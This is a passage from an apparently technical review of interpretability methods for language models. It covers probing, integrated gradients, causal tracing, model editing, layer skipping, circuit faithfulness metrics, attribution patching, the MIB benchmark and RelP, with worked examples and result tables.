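Mersha and Kalita present a profile of relevance by layer for BERT-base, computed from a single sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing". Relevance peaks at layers 4, 8 and 12 and dips at layer 10. They interpret the profile as three stages, in which layers 1 to 4 extract surface features, layers 5 to 8 build contextual meaning, and layers 9 to 12 determine the prediction.

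Five words are too few to establish where a model forms its decisions, and the measure is also doubtful. Mersha and Kalita don't explain how they turn the scores of several tokens into one number per layer. A plain sum can't rank the layers for a particular text. If they added up absolute or normalized scores instead, the peaks could reflect how much positive and negative scores cancel out or how the normalization works.

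They support the profile with a second curve, obtained by applying the trained classifier directly to the hidden states of every layer. Both curves peak at layer 12. The second would be expected to peak there because the classifier was trained only on layer 12's states. Like the logit lens, the classifier may misread earlier states that hold the same information in another form.

A third curve, the average attention to the special first token, stays fairly steady. Mersha and Kalita conclude that relevance changes because the states change, not because attention shifts. The curve can't support this, since the heads could redirect their attention among the five words while the average for the first token stays the same. Replacing one layer's attention weights with those from another review would test the conclusion directly.

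## What early, middle and late layers contribute

Researchers often say that a language model's early layers handle grammar and its late layers handle meaning. This can mean that grammatical information is readable in the early layers, or that the model's output depends on what those layers do with it. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second.

### Readable information and used information

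To find out what is readable from a layer's hidden states, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses those states to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. If the probe does well on new texts, the hidden states carry information about the property.

A probe can read information from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, and the later layers compute 3a. A probe can read b perfectly, but changing b doesn't affect the output, so integrated gradients gives b a score of 0.

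A model can also use information that a simple probe misses. Suppose a and b are each 1 or −1, and the later layers compute a × b. The output depends entirely on whether a and b match, but a linear probe given only a and b can't detect whether they do.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a 12-layer vision transformer they trained to count black shapes. They copied hidden states between runs on two images, one with two shapes and the other with just one of those shapes, and checked whether the predicted count changed.

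One shape appears in both images. In the middle layers, copying its state from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count from such states only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the states no longer changed the prediction. At the special position that feeds the classifier, probes reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the state changed the prediction only in the final layers.

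Language models also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by their alignment with a probe that separates true from false statements, and separately by the gradient of the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on probe alignment and 1% for random features.

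Comparing probe accuracy between layers doesn't show how much each layer contributes to a model's decision. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), layers with equally accurate probes can still differ in their effect on the output.

### The standard picture of BERT

The best-known account of BERT's layers comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which used probes on eight labelling tasks, including parts of speech, phrases, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

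For each task they trained a series of probes. The first received only the word embeddings, the next received the embeddings and layer 1, and so on. The gain from each added layer shows where more examples become solvable. If Δ(ℓ) is the gain from layer ℓ, the expected layer for a task is:

Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over all layers from 1

For example, if layers 1, 2 and 3 add 6, 3 and 1 points to the probe's score, the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5. As a second measure, Tenney and colleagues trained a probe on a weighted combination of all the layers and recorded the weight it learned for each.

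The tasks came in the same general order on both measures: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But in the 24-layer BERT-large, the gains were often largest in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Information about meaning was also spread over much of the network.

This order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place and changed the label to an organization (the sports team) only after the semantic role had become clear.

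Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used". According to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), other researchers heavily contested the pipeline idea because a probe may itself learn the property instead of finding it in the model. Researchers still probe BERT, and *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) found four kinds of grammatical construction easiest to separate in layers 3 to 7.

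### Integrated gradients and reading comprehension

In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) used integrated gradients to study what BERT's layers do when it answers questions. They trained BERT-base to mark the answer to a question in a passage, using questions from SQuAD (passages of 100 to 300 words) and DuoRC (about 500 words).

They defined a layer's role by the words that matter there:

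1. Integrate from a zero vector to the layer's actual states in 50 steps, with the probability of the predicted answer as the target score.
2. Take the norm of the scores at each passage word.
3. Divide by the sum over all passage words, so that each layer's values add up to 1.
4. Select the five words with the highest values.

Step 3 removes any difference in size between layers, so the method can't rank the layers. It shows only how importance is distributed among the words at each depth. The table gives the percentages for words of the answer, question words that also occur in the passage, and words within five places of the answer. The layers are numbered from 0 to 11:

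| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question | SQuAD: nearby | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: question | DuoRC: nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 35.1 | 17.9 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 40.4 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 34.3 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 43.9 | 5.6 | 15.9 |
| 11 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 44.4 | 6.0 | 33.7 |

Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the first layers relate the question to the passage, while later layers concentrate on the answer and its context. In both datasets, the percentage of question words falls across the layers and the percentage of answer words rises. The percentage of words near the answer rises clearly only for SQuAD. For DuoRC, it halves between layers 7 and 10 and then doubles in the last layer.

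The rise in answer words may be only weak evidence of what BERT has learned. The output layer uses each position's last hidden state to score it as a possible start or end of the answer. The answer's positions therefore have to matter in the final layers, whatever the earlier layers do.

More surprisingly, for questions beginning with "how many" or "how much", the share of the passage's numbers included in the top five words rose from 5.6% at layer 0 to 17.7% at layer 10 for SQuAD, and from 12.9% to 22.6% at layer 11 for DuoRC. Ramnath and colleagues wondered why BERT attends to confusing numbers so late and still gets 87% of these SQuAD questions exactly right.

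The scoring method may explain this. Possible answers compete through the softmax function, so a wrong number can lower the right answer's probability. Its score would then be negative, but the norm discards the sign. Adding up the signed scores would show whether these numbers raise or lower the answer's probability in BERT. The study also didn't ablate any states, so it doesn't establish that the layers have the roles it assigns them.

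### Tracing facts through GPT-2

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the states that carry a fact by intervening on the model. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
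3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state to its value from the first run, and measure how much of the probability returns.

They applied this to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. States at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from them.

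Meng and colleagues then restored block outputs instead of whole states. Restoring MLP blocks at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single block usually had almost no effect. The evidence therefore points to a range of middle layers rather than a single one.

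Meng and colleagues propose that middle MLP blocks recall facts about the subject and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, but they searched only at the position of the blank. The two results concern different models and different positions, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Meng and colleagues also computed integrated gradients for the hidden states of several prompts. The maps were scattered and did not highlight the subject's last token or the middle MLP blocks. They aren't closely comparable to causal tracing results, though, because they show the norm of each state's scores, while causal tracing measures recovery from a noisy subject. A better test would start the integration from the noisy run's states and sum the signed scores at each position.

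### The traced layer and the best layer to edit

If a fact is stored in certain layers, those layers seem to be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning for ROME, a method that edits one matrix in one MLP block to make the model give a new answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model.

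For each fact, they traced the layers and edited several of them in turn. They measured an edit's success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in ROME's success each factor explains:

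| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are less decisive than they look. ROME achieved 99% of the possible rise at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Because nearly every edit succeeded, tracing had little variation to explain, and the high figure for the choice of layer probably reflects the failures at the last layer.

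Hase and colleagues found further support for this conclusion when they tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. This left much unexplained, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when the edit used the same noisy subject as causal tracing.

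Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, which is a different question from where an edit works best.

This also makes "the layer that drives the decision" an ambiguous phrase. Suppose two blocks produce the values a and b, and the target score is a + b − ab. Both values are 1 in the original run and 0 in a noisy run, so the score falls from 1 to 0. The usual tests give:

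| Test | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from restoring the value in the noisy run | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing the value in the original run | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the noisy to the original run | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either block alone can produce the full score, neither is necessary, and each gets half of the credit. All three results are correct. Anyone who calls a layer decisive therefore needs to say whether they mean that the answer is readable there, that restoring its state brings the answer back, that removing it does the most damage, or that an edit there works.

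### How large language models use their depth

Researchers have recently examined whether large models need all their layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, usually with ten problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. They skipped one layer at a time by passing its input on unchanged, and measured how this affected later layers and predictions.

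Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a model greatly changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half affected later layers much less, but it changed the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier one did. When they skipped late layers only at earlier tokens, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed. The late layers therefore seem to refine the prediction of the next token without preparing results for the tokens after it.

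The study also compared attribution with ablation for each token and layer. Attribution used integrated gradients for the answer, while ablation replaced the token's hidden state with an average state and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens mattered by both measures until about the middle of the network and very little afterwards. The results were less clear for a question that required two facts.

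*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found the same decline with both attribution and ablation in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the two methods show the same general pattern. Neither study reports a correlation between them, so it isn't known how closely their results match for particular tokens or layers.

The layer-skipping test shows that late layers still affect the current prediction, even as the share attributed to earlier tokens declines. When attributions are complete and share a baseline, their total is the same at every layer, so a lower share for earlier tokens means a higher share for the positions that produce the answer. Both methods show when the prediction stops depending on the earlier tokens' states.

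Where the late phase begins depends on the measure. Hu and colleagues used three:

- the layer where the blocks' outputs stop pointing against the residual stream, on average, and start pointing along it
- the layer where the gap between the logit-lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the five most likely tokens of the two predictions first overlap by more than 30%

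For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, these points came at the following fractions of the network's depth:

| Model | Layers | Change of direction | Half the gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The first measure describes how blocks change the stream, and the other two describe when a fixed readout can recover the answer. The measures needn't agree, and the thresholds of one half and 30% are arbitrary, so the claim that models waste half of their layers is too precise.

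How researchers score a model after removing a layer also affects which layers seem important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. When they compared the probabilities of the given answers, only the early layers seemed critical. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops in performance.

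On GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last layer) of Qwen3-8B caused especially large drops in accuracy, in some cases more than 50 percentage points. Small errors probably add up in long answers. If removing a layer left each token right 99.5% of the time, only 37% of 200-token solutions would contain no errors. This fits the finding that late layers matter for the current token even if they hardly affect later tokens directly.

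Models don't seem to use more of their depth on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no shift to later layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that combine more facts. Hu and colleagues found little difference in depth use between everyday text, school mathematics and competition problems. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth per token either.

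Individual tokens do differ, however, in how early they settle. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers tend to promote frequent words as first guesses, and later layers replace these with words that fit the context. Function words settle earlier than content words and recalled facts. Nguyen's IG-Lens example, where "capital" became readable before "Hanoi", fits this account. A hard problem still contains many easy tokens, so differences between tokens can disappear when researchers average over a whole answer.

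### Which patterns recur

The most common pattern is that early and middle layers affect later computation more than late layers do. It appears in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also found it in protein models, where skipping many late layers barely changed later computation.

There are exceptions. In ESM3, a protein model, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers. Qwen 3 32B used all its layers. Its early layers mostly collected information, which the model began to combine across tokens only around layer 40. So a layer's relative depth is not enough to identify its role in a new model.

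Models of different sizes often do similar work at similar relative depths. Tenney and colleagues saw this in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They tested only this pair of models, but the result suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

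Middle MLP blocks also help recall facts in several decoder models. Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers played a larger part in those models than in GPT-2.

The detailed sequence from parts of speech to coreference has much narrower support, since it rests on probes of BERT that researchers have rarely extended to other models. The shift from question words to answer words likewise comes from one 12-layer encoder, whose output layer scores every position in the passage. A decoder predicts its next token from the last position alone, so attribution in a decoder has to move towards that position instead. The three stages that Mersha and Kalita describe have the weakest support, since they come from a single five-word review.

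## Testing layer attributions by intervening on the model

If attribution scores pick out the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, the behaviour should survive when only the highest-scoring parts work normally. Researchers who study circuits test this in four steps:

1. Score every unit, such as every neuron at every token position, and average the scores over a set of training prompts.
2. Keep the k units with the highest scores. These units are the circuit.
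3. Run the model on new prompts and ablate all the other units at once.
4. Measure how much of the target score is left, and repeat the test for other values of k.

The fewer units a method needs to preserve the behaviour, the better its ranking.

The test depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 would select the same circuit, so a good result doesn't show that the scores have the right size. The first step averages over prompts, so the test can show which units matter for a task but not whether the scores explain a particular decision.

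### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

Let m(M) be the average target score of the full model, m(C) the score with only the circuit C intact, and m(∅) the score with every unit ablated. Circuit researchers define faithfulness as a ratio:

Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the fully ablated model 1, the faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. The ideal value is 1. The ratio can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out units that lower the score.

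Circuit completeness reverses the test by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. It is the same ratio, with the score of the remaining units in place of m(C). If these units score 2, circuit completeness is 1/4 = 0.25. The ideal value is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour. The name is unfortunate because this quantity is unrelated to attributions adding up to a total.

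Circuit completeness detects backup mechanisms that faithfulness misses. In the earlier example, the score is a + b − ab and both values are 1, so either block alone gives the full score. A circuit containing only a therefore has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its circuit completeness is also 1, which is very poor, because b still gives the full score when a is removed.

### How the choice of ablation changes both measures

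Suppose a network adds up the outputs of two units, and the target score is the logit of "are" minus that of "is". Unit a adds 3 on plural prompts and −3 on singular ones. Unit b adds 1 on both. The full score on a plural prompt is 4. The circuit that contains only a gets these results:

| Ablated units take the value | Everything ablated | Only a kept | Faithfulness | Circuit completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
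| Zero | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average over both kinds of prompt | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| On the singular prompt | −2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under zero ablation, b counts as part of the mechanism because it makes "are" more likely. Under the other two ablations it doesn't, because b has the same value whether the subject is singular or plural. All three results are correct, but the ablations test different things. A method that uses the singular prompt as its baseline gives b a score of 0, so a test with zero ablation would penalize the method for a correct score.

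Zero ablation can also create unnatural states that break a model even if the ablated units are unimportant, according to advice cited by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The same advice applies to replacing activations with their averages, though Hanna and colleagues consider this a reasonable alternative in practice. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, instead replace activations with the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss.

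The advantage of using values from a counterfactual prompt is that the model actually produces each of them. But a partly ablated model mixes values from a singular and a plural sentence, so the combination may still be unnatural.

The test may also leave out some layers. Marks and colleagues measure the faithfulness of their circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because they found that components in the earliest layers usually handle specific words. The held-out prompts may not contain the same words as the prompts used to build the circuit. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether the scores in those early layers are right.

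### Activation patching and its one-gradient approximation

Activation patching scores a unit directly. It runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the unit's value a with its value a′ from a second prompt, and records the change in the target score. This requires a separate run for each unit.

Many circuits consist of connections, called edges, instead of units. Every block reads the sum of all earlier outputs from the residual stream, and an edge is the part of that sum that comes from one block or head. Patching an edge changes this part for only one reader. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, has 32,491 edges, so testing all of them on a large set of prompts takes a lot of compute.

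Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from one gradient at the original prompt:

Estimated change = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of units or edges. For an edge, it uses the gradient at the input of the block that the edge feeds into.

Like any plain gradient, it misses effects where the target score has levelled off.

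Attribution patching fails completely for one common target score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's probabilities and the original ones. The divergence is at its minimum, 0, for the unpatched model, so its gradient there is also 0 and every edge gets a score of 0. Integration makes this target score usable because it evaluates the gradient at other points, where it usually isn't 0.

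### What integration repaired

Hanna and colleagues applied IG-inputs to edges, with five steps between the two prompts' embeddings. They compared it with attribution patching on six tasks that GPT-2 small can perform. In one, the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. In another, it must name the country a given capital belongs to. The others concern indirect objects, verb agreement, gender stereotypes about professions, and the category a thing belongs to.

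They selected circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges by absolute score, using a search that starts at the output and adds one edge at a time. They aimed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its edges. The circuits from integration were at least as faithful as those from attribution patching on every task, and more faithful on many. Circuits based on activation patching sometimes did better than both.

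Earlier studies judged attribution patching by how much its circuits overlapped with those researchers had found by intervention. Hanna and colleagues showed that this overlap can be misleading. Both methods found most of the expected attention heads and MLP blocks, but their circuits differed in faithfulness. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still be unfaithful because it lacks an important connection.

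Marks and colleagues integrated over hidden activations instead, mainly to correct estimates in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 sparse-autoencoder features and error terms accounted for most of the performance on verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating a few of the top features destroyed the performance, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

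These figures favour features over neurons, but the comparison is complicated by error terms, because each one is a whole vector while a neuron is one number. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. Circuits small enough for people to inspect are also much less faithful than the large ones. The 86-node circuit that the researchers labelled by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

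### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Separate studies use different tasks and ablations, which makes their results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore built a benchmark with fixed prompts, counterfactuals and measures. It has four tasks:

- completing a sentence with its indirect object ("Mary" if John gives her something)
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
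- choosing the colour of an object from four options, with the answer already in the prompt
- answering school science questions from the ARC collection, which has an easy and a challenging part.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with a small model trained to contain a known circuit. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 small, for example, appears only in the indirect-object task.

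The benchmark doesn't pick one circuit size. It measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculates two areas. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness, which rewards circuits that perform well. The second is the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1. It measures how far the circuits depart from the full model, so 0 is best. Integrated gradients used five steps. The distances from the full model, with counterfactual ablation, were:

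| Task and model | Attribution patching | IG-inputs | IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Indirect object, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colours, Qwen | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Colours, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
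| Colours, Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Science (easy), Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Science (easy), Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Science (challenging), Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average of the rows | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |

Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, so all three methods found real structure. Mueller and colleagues conclude that IG-inputs performs best on average, but on this measure its lead over attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, is very small and comes entirely from the indirect-object task in Qwen. Without that result, attribution patching would average 0.068 and IG-inputs 0.073. IG-activations is often the best of the three on the simpler tasks but clearly the worst on science questions in Llama.

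IG-inputs leads much more clearly on the first area, where higher is better. It beat attribution patching in all 11 combinations of task and model, averaging 1.56 to its 0.93. IG-activations averaged 1.30. But for this measure the researchers select edges by signed score, which leaves out edges that work against the answer. A value of 3.20, which IG-inputs reached for Gemma, means the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. These circuits help find what supports an answer, but they aren't close copies of the model.

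Small circuits have little effect on either area. Circuit size is plotted on a linear scale from 0 to 1, so the widest intervals between sizes contribute the most. The circuit with half of the edges determines 40% of the result, while all the circuits with up to 2% of the edges together determine about 3%. A method could therefore get a distance of 0.03 even if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained 5% of the edges. This makes the benchmark a weak test of circuits as small as those Hanna and colleagues were looking for.

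### When exact effects give worse circuits

Activation patching measures the effect of each edge exactly, but it didn't always find the best circuits. Its distance was 0.02 for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, the best result for that model and task, but 0.49 for Qwen on the same task and 0.36 for Qwen on the colours task. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples because the method is slow, which may partly explain the weaker results. They also point out that it tests one edge at a time, while the benchmark ablates many together.

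The example with two redundant blocks shows how this can happen. Let the score be a + b − ab + 0.1c, with all three values equal to 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Unit | Loss when removed alone | Integrated gradients | Faithfulness if kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Removing one block at a time ranks c first, although keeping c alone preserves only 9% of the behaviour. Integrated gradients ranks a and b first because its path starts with everything at the baseline, where either block alone can raise the score. This is an advantage of dividing up the total change in score over measuring each block's effect separately. For the same reason, a close match with activation patching doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

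The small model's circuit is known, so researchers can test the attributions more directly by checking whether edges in the circuit score higher than edges outside it. The benchmark's metric is the probability that a random edge in the circuit outranks a random edge outside it. This was 0.81 for IG-activations, 0.73 for attribution patching, 0.71 for IG-inputs and only 0.28 for activation patching. IG-activations did better than IG-inputs here, the reverse of their overall order, but this result comes from a single artificial model.

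Integration helped more consistently when Mueller and colleagues scored units instead of edges, which is closer to ordinary layer attribution. It reduced the distance from the full model in 10 of 11 cases, for example from 0.38 to 0.27 for GPT-2. Unit-based circuits were still far worse than edge-based ones, partly because the benchmark counts all of a unit's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size. The units were also coordinates of block outputs, which have no natural axes.

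Matching the baseline to the test also matters. For GPT-2, attribution patching had a distance of 0.29 with average values as the baseline and 0.03 with the counterfactual values used in the test.

Researchers later competed on the benchmark in a shared task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Both approaches are meant to reduce noise in the scores, regardless of which path or gradient produced them.

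### Neurons and block outputs in Llama 3.1 8B

The choice of unit can matter much more than the choice of integration path. Arora and colleagues tested this on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using the prompts of Marks and colleagues. There are four kinds of sentence:

| Kind | Prompt | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | are |
| Inside a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | like |
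| After a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | does |
| After a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | have |

For each kind, they scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts that differ in the subject's number, using IG-activations with ten backward passes. The target score was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They then tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages.

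Circuits built from MLP activations (the values before the down-projection) were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from MLP outputs. This held in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

This changes how to read the earlier result that 1,500 neurons have less effect than 100 features. Those neurons were output coordinates, so the comparison was between features and arbitrary directions in a space with no natural axes. Using MLP activations instead removed most of the gap, though sparse-autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits under integrated gradients.

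The choice of unit also affects which layers seem to matter. Most of the highest-scoring MLP outputs were in the last two layers. The highest-scoring MLP activations were spread more evenly over the network, while those of the residual stream tended to be in later layers. A researcher who counted the top units per layer would therefore reach different conclusions about the same model and task depending on whether the scores came from before or after the down-projection.

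Residual-stream circuits have an additional disadvantage in this test. Replacing one coordinate of the stream at layer 10 with its average also erases whatever layers 1 to 9 wrote there. A circuit must therefore keep the coordinate at every layer that the information passes through. It needs to include an MLP neuron only once, because the stream carries the neuron's output to later layers.

Arora and colleagues examined in detail a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The highest-scoring neurons at the subject and the preposition after it were generally in middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. Those at the last word before the verb were mostly in very late layers and responded to the form of the coming verb. This resembles what Meng and colleagues found for facts in GPT-2 XL.

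### RelP and its linearized model

The remaining gap between neurons and features closed when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, or RelP. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe the method, which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time. It has the same form as attribution patching, a change in activation multiplied by a gradient, but takes the gradient from an altered copy of the model. The copy gives the same output for the prompt. During the backward pass, it treats some of its parts as constants:

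- the divisor of each normalization
- the weights of each attention head
- the curved part of each activation function.

Llama's activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. The third change treats σ(x) as a constant when computing the gradient. For x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, so gradient × input gives 2.18, more than the whole output. With σ(x) fixed at 0.88, the gradient is 0.88 and gradient × input gives 1.76, the same as the output.

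Llama's MLP blocks also multiply pairs of values. If a pair is 3 and 4, the product is 12, but gradient × input gives 12 to each value, or 24 in total. RelP halves the gradient at such a multiplication, so each value gets 6. With a baseline of zero, these rules make the scores add up to the target score in models like Llama, without integration.

RelP needs only one backward pass. In the verb-agreement test, it did better than integrated gradients with ten passes for every kind of unit except residual-stream features, where it brought no improvement. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons per token position were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness.

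Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment without counterfactual prompts, using zero as the baseline for the scores. MLP activations again gave the smallest circuits among the model's own units, and RelP again needed fewer of these activations than integrated gradients did.

Arora and colleagues then tested the connections between neurons, comparing RelP with ten-step IG-inputs starting from 1,000 neurons and up to 500,000 possible edges. The best version of RelP, which measured direct effects by blocking the routes through intervening MLP blocks, reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. That is far too many edges for anyone to read, and Arora and colleagues say that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

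The reason a single gradient beats ten is less certain. Arora and colleagues, citing measurements by Makino and colleagues, suggest that ten points may be too few, but they don't report whether 100 or 1,000 would close the gap. The altered gradient may also suit this test better, because fixing the normalization and activation functions removes local fluctuations that don't carry over to large changes.

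### How far the advantage of RelP extends

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with the exact effects of activation patching. They used 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better on the residual stream, but its gains for attention outputs were smaller.

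This may follow from treating attention weights as constants, because the altered gradient then leaves out a unit's effect on which positions a head attends to. In the earlier one-number example, a head read the values 1 and 5 with weights fixed at ½. RelP would give a score of 0 to a unit that only shifted those weights towards the 5.

The correlation test also doesn't include integrated gradients, so it shows only that RelP is better than an ordinary single gradient. In their second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with ten-step integrated gradients on verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The two were about equally faithful for circuits of features with all error terms included. RelP was better for neurons, and for features when the error terms of attention and MLP blocks were left out.

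On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Arora and colleagues call RelP the best attribution method, but their own figures for Llama don't support this. The distances from the full model were:

| Task | Attribution patching | IG-inputs | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colours | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Science (easy) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
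| Science (challenging) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

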